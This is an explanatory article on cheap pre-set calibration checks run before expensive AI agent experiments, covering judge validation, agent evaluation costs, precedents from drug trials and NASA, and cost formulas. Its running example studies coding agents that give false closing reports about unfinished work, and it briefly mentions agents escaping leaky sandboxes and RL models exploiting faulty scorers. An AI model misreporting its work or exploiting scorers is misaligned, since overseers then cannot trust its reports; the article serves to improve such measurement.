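# Cheap calibration gates before expensive experiments on AI agents

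## What a calibration gate is and why agent experiments need one

A calibration gate is a cheap check on a measuring setup that researchers run before an expensive experiment. They write down beforehand what counts as passing, and the experiment goes ahead only if the check passes. Otherwise, they stop or repair the setup first. Gates are useful in research on AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. A single study can need thousands of rollouts, each of which is one complete run of an agent on one task.

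Suppose a team wants to know whether a reworded instruction makes a coding agent more honest about work it failed to finish. The team plans to run each of 100 tasks five times for every combination of three models and four versions of the instruction, for a total of 6,000 rollouts that will cost about $11,000. The team doesn't have time to read 6,000 transcripts, so another language model will read each one and judge whether the agent's closing report was true.

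Before paying for the experiment, the team takes 20 transcripts from earlier work, ten with true reports and ten with false ones, and has the model label them. To pass, the model must match the human labels on at least 16. It matches on 11, about as many as random guessing would. The team also checks the agent's past results on the 100 planned tasks and finds that it solved 97, leaving almost no failures it could lie about. The check costs a few dollars, and either problem would have made the $11,000 experiment worthless.

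### The terms

Names for the parts of an agent experiment vary. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a rollout, and other authors use "trajectory". The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. SWE-Agent, for instance, is a scaffold with its own command interface for editing code. As the Anthropic guide points out, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

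A grader is whatever turns a rollout into a score. It can be a program that runs unit tests, a person with a scoring sheet, or another model. When the grader is a model, researchers call it a judge, and the transcript reader in the honesty study is an example.

Calibration means checking or adjusting a measuring setup against cases whose answer is known, as a shopkeeper tests a scale with a one-kilogram weight. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), a set of scientific discovery tasks for agents, does a simple version of this by requiring that an agent that does nothing score 0 and a reference solution score 1. In statistics, calibration instead means the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which is not what a calibration gate checks. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this statistical sense if it rains on 80 percent of the days given an 80 percent chance of rain. Shi, Sun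 and colleagues (2026) also use the statistical sense in *EarlyEval*, where they halt a rollout at a "calibrated" confidence threshold.

A pilot is a small trial of the real procedure, run to learn about the procedure rather than to answer the research question. It can be as small as one run. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an eleven-cent probe run predicted the cost of a coding task under other instructions and effort settings with a typical error of 36 percent, compared with 161 percent with no measurement.

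A pilot is a gate only if a rule set in advance ties its result to a decision about the next, more expensive stage. The requirement of 16 matches out of 20 is such a rule, and the next stage is the main run of 6,000 rollouts. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how neural networks represent data, gives a real example. The researchers had listed at most four candidate estimators beforehand. All of them failed a preliminary check, so the researchers did not run the test that depended on them.

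A proxy is a measurement used in place of a more expensive one. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, used single-turn chat as a proxy for agent behavior. It studied activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push its behavior in some direction. Pinto's rule was to drop any model family whose chat behavior changed by less than 25 percentage points. This proxy could mislead, because steering may affect chat and agent rollouts differently.

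Gates make errors, of two kinds. In a false stop, the gate halts a study that would have worked. In a false pass, it lets through a study that cannot work. With the 16-out-of-20 rule, a judge that is right 90 percent of the time still has about a 4 percent chance of failing through bad luck, which would be a false stop. A judge that is right only 70 percent of the time has about a 24 percent chance of passing, and if the team is looking for a small difference between instructions, that is a false pass. (Both figures are binomial arithmetic and assume that the judge's errors are independent.)

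### Why the main run is expensive

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University, provides one of the fullest public accounts of what agent experiments cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 rollouts across 9 models and 9 benchmarks for about $40,000. Each benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader, and the nine covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The average was about $1.84 a rollout, the rate used to calculate the $11,000 in the honesty study.

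Costs varied widely around that average. A pass over the cheapest benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, cost $13 on average across models, and a pass over the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, cost more than $450. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, or roughly $67 for each of the benchmark's 300 tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examined the leaderboard's records when they covered 242 agent runs worth about $46,000. On the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32.00. The most expensive single pass, over GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions, cost $2,829 before discounts.

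Much of the cost comes from the number of steps. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and Kapoor and colleagues put a typical agent rollout at hundreds of thousands of tokens. Most of those are tokens the model reads. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, describe the mechanism in the coding agent they studied: at every step the scaffold sends the model the whole history so far, unchanged, plus whatever the last action returned. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the model reads in total about

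*k* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

tokens over the rollout, leaving aside the opening instruction. With 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each, the finished transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.45 million. At 100 steps the transcript doubles and the reading roughly quadruples, to 9.9 million.

Bai and colleagues found that agentic coding tasks used about 3,500 times as many tokens as single-round reasoning problems and 1,200 times as many as multi-round chats about code. Providers steeply discount text that the model has already processed, but in the study's closer look at Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading was still the largest cost even at the discounted rate. The shopping agents in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) read an average of 410,900 tokens per rollout and wrote 5,700, a ratio of 72 to 1. Those agents ran on self-hosted models,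 but the simulated customer and the judge still added $0.59 per rollout in metered fees.

Agent experiments also need repeated runs, because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agent configurations ten times over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 rollouts in all. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. Scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be luck. Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports one model scoring anywhere from 0.000 to 0.679 across three runs of one task, with the software reset to the same starting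 state each time.

Most of the leaderboard's figures come from one attempt per task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, estimates that eight repeats would raise the $40,000 cost to about $320,000. The leaderboard has since grown to 26,597 rollouts, according to Princeton University's *HAL* website, and the team has paused adding new models so it can work on measuring reliability.

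All of these quantities multiply:

total cost = tasks × repeats × models × scaffolds × conditions × cost per rollout

*AgentAssay* (2026) calculates the cost of a modest experiment with one agent. Running 50 scenarios 100 times each takes 5,000 runs, which cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 a run. The factors also interact. In the HAL experiments on Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

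The HAL experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so it's worth asking whether prices have since fallen enough to make the problem go away. They had not by mid-2026. OpenHands, which makes a coding agent, publishes an index of how well and how cheaply different models do five kinds of software work. Shi and colleagues retrieved its costs in June 2026 for one pass over each benchmark, meaning one agent attempting every task:

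| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
| SWT-bench | Writing tests | 500 | $735 | $460 | $810 |
| Commit0 | Building software from scratch | 54 | $674 | $300 | $64 |
| GAIA | Gathering information | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Front-end work | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |

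It is unclear which model the "Claude 5" column refers to, because the index's June 2, 2026 snapshot on Hugging Face has no model of that name in its top fifteen, and its leading Claude entry is Claude Opus 4.8. The costs are fairly certain, though. In the table, one attempt per task by three models adds up to $11,541, or about $2.22 a rollout. GAIA alone costs more than ten times as much with one model as with another, so a budget worked out for one model can be badly wrong for the next.

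These prices also cover only a single pass, and Shi and colleagues note that one development cycle may involve dozens of passes as a team adjusts prompts and scaffolds. Researchers have found ways to shrink the main run by dropping uninformative tasks or stopping rollouts early, but a smaller run still produces worthless results if the grader is broken.

### What a gate can protect

A calibration gate most obviously saves money, and it also saves researchers' time. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it, and that running one serially could take weeks more. A gate can also protect the validity of the conclusion. One HAL scaffold included actual benchmark tasks among its built-in examples, and the team learned this only after it had finished running that agent, so it had to throw the results out. Test data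 need protection too, since a team that repairs its setup while looking at test results gradually fits the setup to the test. A gate can also protect systems outside the test. An agent with a browser or a command line can act on real websites and machines if its sandbox has a hole, and it is much better to discover this after ten rollouts than after ten thousand.

### Other things called gates

People who work on AI use "gate" for at least three different controls, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what passing one means.

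A gate in a research program is a check on whether a study is worth running. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) used a decision document for each series of experiments to set the rules, the exclusions and the consequences of each result before anyone read the results. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) likewise fixed a threshold for each gate and the consequences of failing it, and prohibited lowering a threshold after seeing data.

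A safety threshold determines whether a developer may release a model, usually based on whether the model has some dangerous capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. A research gate can give the opposite result for the same model, because passing it can depend on whether the grader works rather than on how dangerous the model is.

A runtime check allows or blocks an agent's actions while it works. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes one for an agent that runs laboratory measurements. A person first approves the plan, including which samples the agent may measure and how many injections it may make. Software then compares every submission with fixed criteria, and an emergency stop blocks new submissions. These controls are outside the agent's own decision process and operate for as long as the agent does, whereas a research gate operates only before the main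 run.

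## Where the practice comes from and who uses it

Most parts of a calibration gate are older than AI agents. Drug regulators, aerospace engineers, medical statisticians and psychologists each developed some of them, usually after expensive or dangerous failures. There is little direct evidence of how these ideas reached AI research. AI researchers use words such as "pilot", "go/no-go" and "preregistration", which suggests they borrowed from these fields, but machine learning also had its own reasons to test things at small scale first.

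### Drug trials and engineering reviews

Until the early 1960s, American drug companies could test a new drug on patients with almost no planning. A former chief counsel of the US Food and Drug Administration, quoted in Junod's history *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, described how a company physician would hand out samples to local doctors. A doctor might write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they all got along fine. Then thalidomide, a sleeping pill popular in Europe, turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress passed a law requiring evidence from controlled studies, and regulations in 1963 defined the phases of drug testing more clearly.

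US rules still use these phases, which the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* describes. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and examines side effects and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, in at most several hundred patients, and phase 3 extends the testing to as many as several thousand. Phase 1 must also provide enough information to design a scientifically valid phase 2, and a pilot serves much the same purpose for an agent experiment.

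Dividing the work into phases doesn't settle when to stop, and cancer researchers developed numerical rules for that. *Re-formulating Gehan’s design as a flexible two-stage single-arm trial* describes what was perhaps the first design for phase 2 cancer trials, by the statistician Edmund Gehan. Doctors treat a small first group and continue only if at least one patient's tumor responds. In a typical version, the first group has 14 patients and the drug is worth pursuing if it helps at least 20 percent of them. If the true rate is 20 percent, the chance that none of the 14 responds is

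0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

so the rule wrongly stops a drug of that quality about 4 percent of the time. It is much worse at catching weak drugs. One that helps only 5 percent of patients still has a 51 percent chance of producing at least one response among 14, which would be a false pass.

Richard Simon's two-stage designs later replaced Gehan's as the usual approach. They let researchers require more than one response before continuing, and they set the group sizes to limit both kinds of error with as few patients as possible. *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs* says such trials serve to make a "go/no-go" decision about phase 3, and adds that they benefit patients ethically because fewer receive an ineffective treatment. These designs contributed stop rules with known error rates, such as the 16-out-of-20 rule in the honesty study.

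Staged decisions entered engineering through management. In the 1960s NASA adopted phased project planning. According to NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines*, its purpose was to give managers an adequate basis for decisions as a project moved through defined phases. The phases also marked clear points at which NASA could redirect or end a project.

NASA later added "Key Decision Points" in response to criticism from Congress's auditors and other outside reviewers, which suggests that phases alone were not enough. NASA Goddard's *7120.5D*, a short guide to the revised rules, explains that these points force managers to decide consciously whether a project is ready for its next phase. Without them, a project can move into its next phase just because nobody stopped it.

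Companies use a similar procedure, often called stage-gate, to develop products. At each gate, a manager or committee reviews the business case, the risks and the available staff and money, and decides whether work continues. This use of "gate" is the closest to its meaning in AI research. But a committee relies on its judgment on the day, so it can talk itself into continuing more easily than a team that has already written down a passing score, such as 16 out of 20.

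### Pilot studies and preregistration

Medical researchers ran pilot studies long before they agreed on what a pilot was for. Many treated it as a small version of the main trial and tested whether the treatment worked, although a pilot is usually too small to show that. Lancaster (2015), in *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!*, recounts the attempts to correct this. In 2004 she and two colleagues listed seven proper objectives for a pilot, including testing the study protocol and data forms, estimating how many people would agree to take part, and choosing the main outcome measure.

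Practice changed slowly. Another team reviewed 54 pilot and feasibility studies published in 2007 and 2008 and found that 81 percent still tested hypotheses. In a separate review, 27 of 28 pilot drug trials contained little or no discussion of planning the future trial, even though that planning was supposed to be the reason for running them.

The most detailed standard came in 2016, when Eldridge, Chan and colleagues extended CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomized trials, to pilots in *CONSORT 2010 statement*. They defined a pilot as a study of whether a future trial can and should be done, and if so, how. They also asked researchers to report any criteria they had set in advance for deciding whether to proceed. The UK's National Institute for Health Research, a major funder, already expected applicants to list such criteria.

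One of their examples is a pilot of a training program for family doctors. The investigators set four thresholds: at least half of the practices they contacted would take part, at least 70 percent of the recruited doctors would attend all three workshops, average satisfaction would reach 65 percent, and less than 10 percent of the data in each questionnaire would be missing. Only 24 percent of the practices agreed. The investigators concluded that they should change the protocol, not that the trial was impossible.

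Eldridge and colleagues favor this flexibility and advise treating many progression criteria as guidelines, partly because a small pilot can miss a threshold by chance. They mention the growing use of a middle zone between stopping and going ahead, and suggest that someone independent of the trial team help decide whether the proposed changes are realistic. Some AI researchers have been stricter. *Located but Not Releasable*, for example, prohibited lowering a threshold after seeing data. Both positions make sense, because a recruitment problem may have an obvious fix, but lowering the threshold for a weak measurement doesn't improve the measurement.

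Social scientists raise a more basic objection to stopping early. EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and governance, warns in *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies* that deciding whether to continue based on initial results adds to the "file drawer" problem. Studies that found nothing stay unpublished, so the published ones give a misleading picture.

How much this objection matters for a gate depends on what the gate measures. If a judge fails to label 20 known transcripts correctly, that isn't evidence about whether the reworded instruction makes agents more honest, so stopping there hides no finding on the research question. The objection applies more to Pinto's rule, which kept only the model families in which activation steering already worked to some degree in chat. Readers need to know about the dropped families to interpret the results from the others.

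The dated record comes from preregistration. In the early 2010s, psychologists found that other teams could not reproduce many published results. One cause was that researchers could try several outcomes, exclusions and analyses, then report whichever one worked. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Preregistration removes most of the freedom to choose what to report afterward, because researchers write the plan down first, somewhere they can't quietly edit it.

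Some journals went further and began accepting studies based on their plans, before any results existed. EGAP similarly recommends writing down the questions a pilot should answer, then reporting each result with the design decision it led to. In its hypothetical example, 10 percent of participants have trouble hearing a video, so the researchers add subtitles for the main study.

### The route into AI research

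Machine learning researchers had their own reason to start small: training large models is expensive. A model's error often falls along a smooth curve as data and computing power increase, so a team can train several small models, fit the curve and estimate a large model's error before paying to train it. Researchers also try new methods on small models first to find bugs. Neither practice requires a written stop rule, and teams often don't write one.

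The best-known advice of this kind for newcomers to AI safety is Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024). Perez, who works at Anthropic, wrote it for people doing experiments on language models, including many he supervised. He builds on Jacob Steinhardt's argument that researchers should reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. With language models, he notes, this can take as little as one message sent from a phone. He estimates that researchers who test ideas in the quickest available way can learn at least ten times as much in the same time.

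Perez gives an order for trying an idea, and advises skipping a step only for a very strong reason:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various models in an ordinary chat window, and improve the prompt as mistakes appear.
2. Add one to ten ideal examples to the prompt by hand.
3. Find a source of labeled data and put as many examples as possible into the prompt.
4. Sample many answers and keep the best one according to an automatic scorer, a method known as best-of-N.
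5. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples.
6. Use reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores for its own outputs. Perez calls this "generally a last resort" because it is slow, expensive and complicated to code.

The fourth step comes closest to a calibration gate. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever its scorer rewards, so a faulty scorer can ruin the run. Best-of-N uses the same scorer without training the model, and a researcher who reads the top-scoring answers can quickly see whether the scorer rewards the wrong thing.

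Perez also suggests shrinking experiments by using a smaller model where possible and 300 to 1,000 test examples instead of a full test set. He recommends that experiments a researcher runs often take no more than about 16 hours, so that one can run overnight and the next can start the following day.

None of this is fully a gate, because Perez sets no pass mark in advance. His method is exploratory, and the researcher is supposed to keep changing the prompt as problems appear. That works well for building a judge, but certifying one requires fresh transcripts. If a team rewords the judge's prompt until it gets 16 of the same 20 transcripts right, it has partly fitted the prompt to those 20. The method also starts in a chat window, where an agent's behavior over 50 steps with tools may never appear.

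Newcomers still come across the advice through links in a January 2025 post on research workflows, 2026 recruitment notices for LASR Labs (a training program for AI safety researchers), and a June 2026 reading list. These links don't show how many newcomers follow it. Newer guidance, such as Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, deals with agents more directly.

### The practice in 2026

By 2026 some AI researchers were publishing their gates along with their results, as in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* and *From Plato to Aristotle*. Readers can then compare what the researchers promised with what they did. These are individual preprints, so they can't show how common the practice is.

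A different version exists in programs that coordinate outside contributors. Wiser Human, which runs open research on how to design the environments of AI agents so that safer behavior becomes more likely, puts every experiment through the same progression:

| Stage | What contributors run | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simplified scenario on a small or open-weight model, to look for any useful signal | Nothing, or less than $50 |
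| 2 | A test of whether the result generalizes, on 3 to 10 frontier models from several families | $200 to $5,000 |
| 3 | A pilot deployment in a realistic agent environment with outside partners | Not yet set |

Elsewhere in its instructions, Wiser Human puts the low end of stage 2's cost at $500. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a contributor with a suitable computer can usually run stage 1 for free. Wiser Human pays the computing costs of approved experiments, but it has to secure additional funding before it commits to a stage 2 test. To propose an experiment, contributors fill in a card that specifies what to test, which models to use and what success looks like. Wiser Human reviews the card and confirms any funding before the work can start.

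Taking ten ideas straight to stage 2 would cost $5,000 to $50,000 at the higher estimate. Screening all ten first costs less than $500, and if two pass, their stage 2 tests add $1,000 to $10,000.

Wiser Human's general instructions set no common pass mark for moving from stage 1 to stage 2, so the arrangement resembles a NASA review more than Gehan's rule. Stage 1 is also a proxy. An intervention might do nothing for a small model that can barely follow the task but still work on a frontier model, so stage 1 would produce a false stop. An intervention can also work on the small model and fail on the frontier model, which is one reason for having stage 2.

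### Who has an incentive to use a gate

Explanations of who uses gates rest mostly on reasoning about costs, with some evidence from medicine.

Researchers who pay for their own experiments probably gain the most from an early stop. If the honesty study fails because of a bad judge, someone paying from savings loses $11,000 and may not be able to afford a second attempt. This is an inference, but two examples fit it. Pinto, who used a gate, is an independent researcher, and Wiser Human runs its cheap first stage before it has to find more money. Independent researchers may also use gates because a published gate log gives readers a reason to trust someone without a well-known institution behind them.

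For a laboratory with plenty of computing power, a calibration gate may not be worth it. Labeling transcripts by hand takes staff time, and waiting for the result delays everyone. If the main run finishes overnight and the computers would otherwise sit idle, running it may be the quickest way to find out whether the setup works. Perez's advice lends this some support, since he tells researchers to aim to have some experiment running at almost all times. That doesn't mean laboratories skip checks, and Perez also wants the cheapest test first because it saves time. The argument for skipping the gate also weakens as runs become more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues had a substantial budget but still left out one run because of its cost.

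Publication is the incentive with the best evidence, though that evidence comes from medicine. Lancaster wrote in 2015 that pilot and feasibility studies had "seldom reached publication", when introducing a journal founded partly to change that. According to *Methods and processes for development of a CONSORT extension*, the journal had published 61 papers by March 2016, and 21 of them reported results of pilot or feasibility work. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* reports that most journals had no editorial policy on pilots, which made consistent decisions about them harder.

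AI researchers probably face a similar problem. A study that stops at its gate has no main result, so a conference reviewer may reject it. Researchers can post a stopped study as a preprint without persuading an editor that it is interesting. But a researcher whose next job depends on accepted papers still has a reason to continue a doubtful study, or to drop it without reporting it. If many researchers drop such studies without reporting them, gates that passed will be overrepresented in the published record, and nobody can use it to estimate how often gates stop a study.

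Funders can change these incentives more easily than individual researchers can. When the National Institute for Health Research asks for progression criteria in the application, applicants have to think about stopping before they receive any money. Wiser Human has similar influence over the experiments it pays for.

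## Deciding whether a gate is worth having and what to check first

A gate costs money, and it sometimes stops a study that would have worked. Whether it is worth having depends on six quantities, which a team can estimate roughly in advance:

- *C*, the cost of the main run
- *c*, the cost of the gate
- *p*, the chance that the setup has a fatal flaw, meaning one that makes the result worth nothing
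- *d*, the chance that the gate catches a fatal flaw
- *f*, the chance that the gate stops a sound study
- *V*, the value of a sound result, in the same currency as the costs

### When a gate pays for itself

Without a gate, the team always pays *C* and gets a sound result with probability 1 − *p*. On average it ends up with

(1 − *p*) × *V* − *C*

With a gate, the team pays *c* first. If the gate fails the setup, rightly or wrongly, the team spends nothing more. If a flaw slips through, the team loses *C*. If the setup is sound and passes, the team gains *V* − *C*. The average is now

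(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)(*V* − *C*) − *p*(1 − *d*)*C* − *c*

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the gain from having the gate, and the gain is positive when

*p* × *d* × *C* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × (*V* − *C*)

The left side is the money the team saves by not running experiments that would have failed. The right side is the cost of the gate plus the losses from false stops. Each false stop costs the team *V* − *C* rather than *V*, because the team doesn't spend *C* on the main run.

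Suppose the main run costs $5,000, the gate costs $50, and a sound result is worth $20,000. The study has a 30 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and the gate catches 80 percent of such flaws. The gate then saves 0.3 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $1,200 on average. If it also stops 10 percent of sound studies, each worth $15,000 after the cost of the run, it loses 0.7 × 0.10 × $15,000, or $1,050. After the $50 for the gate, the team is only $100 better off. If the false-stop rate is 2 percent, the loss falls to $210 and the gain rises to $940.

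At the 10 percent rate, false stops cost 21 times as much as the gate itself, so spending more on a better gate is usually worthwhile. Doubling its price to $100 would be well worth it if the extra transcripts cut the false-stop rate to 2 percent.

The value of the result matters too. This table keeps the other numbers the same:

| False-stop rate | Sound result worth $10,000 | Worth $20,000 | Worth $50,000 |
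|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | gain $1,080 | gain $940 | gain $520 |
| 10% | gain $800 | gain $100 | lose $2,000 |
| 20% | gain $450 | lose $950 | lose $5,150 |

If failing the gate means abandoning the study, the gate shouldn't be stricter just because the study is important, since more is lost when an important study is stopped by mistake.

The chance of a fatal flaw is hard to estimate, but a rough figure is often enough. In the $20,000 example, a gate with a 2 percent false-stop rate pays for itself if that chance is above about 8 percent. With a 10 percent false-stop rate, the chance has to be above 28 percent. Serious flaws seem to be common in published benchmarks. Ndzomga cites a review by Zhu and colleagues (2025), in which seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks let a trivial agent pass tasks or gave credit for wrong answers. Not all of those faults would ruin every study, but given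 how common they were, 30 percent seems a reasonable guess for the chance of a fatal flaw in a setup nobody has checked.

The honesty study's gate, which protects an $11,000 main run, does well by this formula. Its 16-out-of-20 rule has a false-stop rate of 4.3 percent for a judge that is right 90 percent of the time, and it stops 76 percent of judges that are right only 70 percent of the time. If there is a 30 percent chance that the judge is that bad, and labeling costs $100 in time, the gate saves about $2,500 on average and is worth having unless a sound result is worth more than roughly $90,000.

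The formula can understate a gate's value for two reasons. First, it treats a flawed result as worth nothing, but a wrong result that other people believe can do harm. If that harm costs $5,000, each caught flaw saves $10,000 instead of $5,000, and the gate's gain rises from $100 to $1,300. Second, the formula assumes that the team would do the main run even without a gate. If the chance of a flaw were 80 percent, running without a gate would lose $1,000 on average, so a sensible team would drop the study. With the gate and its 10 percent false-stop rate, the same study would be worth $1,850 on average.

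### When the team can repair the flaw

So far, a failed gate has meant the end of the study. But a team that finds a bad judge can often rewrite the judge's prompt or use a better model. Let *r* be the cost of investigating and attempting a repair, and *s* the chance that the repair works. If the team can tell whether it worked, the gain from the gate becomes

*p* × *d* × [*C* + *s*(*V* − *C*) − *r*] − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r* − *c*

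The false-stop term is smaller because a team that investigates a false alarm loses only the cost of the investigation and then runs the study. With a $500 repair that always works, the gain in the earlier example rises from $100 to $4,595 with a 10 percent false-stop rate. If the repair works only half the time, the gain is $2,795.

This calculation assumes that without a gate the flaw would go unnoticed, or that the team would have no money left to run the study again. If the team would have found the flaw afterward, repaired it and paid for a second run, catching it early saves only the cost of the first run. The calculation also assumes that the repair works, which the team has to confirm on fresh transcripts.

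### What to check first

A team usually has several things to check, such as the judge, the tasks and the sandbox. If any failure stops the study, the order of the checks affects how much work the team does, because the team skips the checks that come after a failure.

Suppose one check costs $1 and has a 5 percent chance of failing, another costs $10 and has a 40 percent chance of failing, and the team skips the second check if the first one fails. The expected cost is $1 + 0.95 × $10 = $10.50 if the $1 check goes first, and $10 + 0.60 × $1 = $10.60 if the $10 check goes first.

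The general rule is to divide each check's cost by its chance of failing and run the checks from the lowest ratio to the highest. Here the ratio is 20 for the $1 check and 25 for the $10 check. If two checks cost *a* and *b* and have chances *x* and *y* of failing, running the first one first has an expected cost of *a* + (1 − *x*)*b*, and the reverse order has an expected cost of *b* + (1 − *y*)*a*. The first expression is smaller exactly when *a*/*x* is smaller than *b*/*y*. In a longer list, swapping any two neighbors that are out of order lowers the expected cost, so sorting by this ratio gives the best order.

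Ünlüyurt (2025) reviews research on this question in *Sequential testing problem* and gives the same rule for any number of independent checks that must all pass. Engineers use the rule to find faults, and *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) derives it for a machine with exactly one broken part. Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar apply the idea to factory inspections in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* and extend it to items that workers can fix after a failed test.

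Choosing the right order saved only ten cents in the example, but it can save more. If the $1 check had a 40 percent chance of failing and the $10 check had a 5 percent chance, running the $1 check first would cost $7.00 on average, and running the $10 check first would cost $10.95. For agent experiments, the cost should include people's time, because a check that uses no computing power can still take a researcher two days to do by hand.

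The rule can go wrong when checks depend on each other. Suppose two checks both detect unsolvable tasks. Once one has passed, the other is much less likely to fail, so its original ratio is out of date. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for dependent checks is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is rarely a serious obstacle for a research team, since four checks have only 24 possible orders and a short program can compare them all. Estimating how much one result changes the chance of another is harder. Ünlüyurt also discusses running checks in batches when each batch has a fixed overhead. If starting an agent's test environment takes an hour, it may be quicker to run three checks while it is open than to stop after each one.

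### Steinhardt's essay

Perez's advice builds on Jacob Steinhardt's 2018 essay *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the best-known statement of this reasoning among alignment researchers. The essay treats a project as a series of steps with uncertain outcomes, all of which must succeed. Steinhardt used to do the easy steps first. Then he would reach a hard step, find it was impossible, and have to throw away the easy work.

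Steinhardt recommends starting with whichever step is most informative per unit of time, and he gives two ways to calculate this. That isn't always the hardest step, because steps can be hard in different ways. A long calculation that a researcher has done many times takes days but will probably work. A short, unfamiliar step is more likely to fail and takes less time, so it should come first.

One is the expected time saved. In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90 percent chance of success, while a hard task takes four hours and has a 40 percent chance. Doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average, because there is a 10 percent chance that it fails and the four-hour task can be skipped. Doing the hard task first saves only 18 minutes on average, from a 60 percent chance of skipping the 30-minute task, so the easy task should go first. Steinhardt warns that this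 method becomes unmanageable with more than a few tasks, because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. For independent tasks, though, the ratio rule gives the best order without comparing them all. It also puts the easy task first here, since 30 minutes divided by 0.1 is 300 and 240 divided by 0.6 is 400.

His other method assumes that a failure can show up at any moment during a task instead of only at the end. The failure rate is then

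ln(1 / chance of success) / time

which comes to about 0.35 percent per minute for the easy task and 0.38 percent for the hard one. Now the hard task should go first, by a small margin, since it will probably fail well before the four hours are up.

Which method suits a calibration check depends on whether a failure can show up before the check finishes. If a judge must label at least 16 of 20 transcripts correctly and a team checks them one at a time, the team can stop at the fifth mistake. The ratio rule is better suited to a check that reports results only when a batch job finishes.

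More broadly, Steinhardt recommends that researchers "de-risk" every part of a project before carrying any of it out, by looking for a quick way to learn whether each part is feasible. Before setting up a large dataset, for example, a researcher can download a few thousand items and read some of them. He also suggests replacing a difficult component with one that cheats, for instance by looking at the answers. If the whole system still performs badly, building the real component won't help. Someone studying agents could do the same by giving the judge the correct label for each transcript and checking whether the rest of the analysis then detects a difference between instructions.

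He offers these as working habits, without controlled evidence. He reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting the approach and then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes contributed. He also says the probabilities in his examples are made up and that in practice he sorts tasks into rough groups.

The approach works better for measuring instruments than for research ideas. A judge that can't correctly label 20 known transcripts is unfit for the study. But a failed experiment may have tested only one of a thousand versions of an idea, as Steinhardt points out, and he advises asking why it failed before giving up on the idea. That question is harder to answer when several things are wrong at once. If a setup has three parts that each have a 70 percent chance of being right, all three are right only 34 percent of the time. Checking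 each part separately shows which one is wrong, while a disappointing result from the whole setup doesn't.

### Making the main run smaller

Instead of adding a gate, a team can make the main run cheaper, so that a failure wastes less money. The simplest way is to use fewer tasks. Ndzomga proposes keeping only those that past agents have solved between 30 and 70 percent of the time. A task that every agent solves can't separate a good agent from a bad one, and neither can a task that every agent fails. In a standard statistical model of tests, the information a task provides is proportional to

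pass rate × (1 − pass rate)

which is 0.25 for a task with a 50 percent pass rate, 0.21 at 30 or 70 percent, and only 0.03 at 97 percent.

Across seven benchmarks, this filter removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks. It saved a median of about $95 per agent on the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified and $189 on Online Mind2Web. The rankings stayed mostly the same, with an average correlation of 0.94 between the short and full versions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random subsets of the same size sometimes did much worse, with correlations as low as 0.54.

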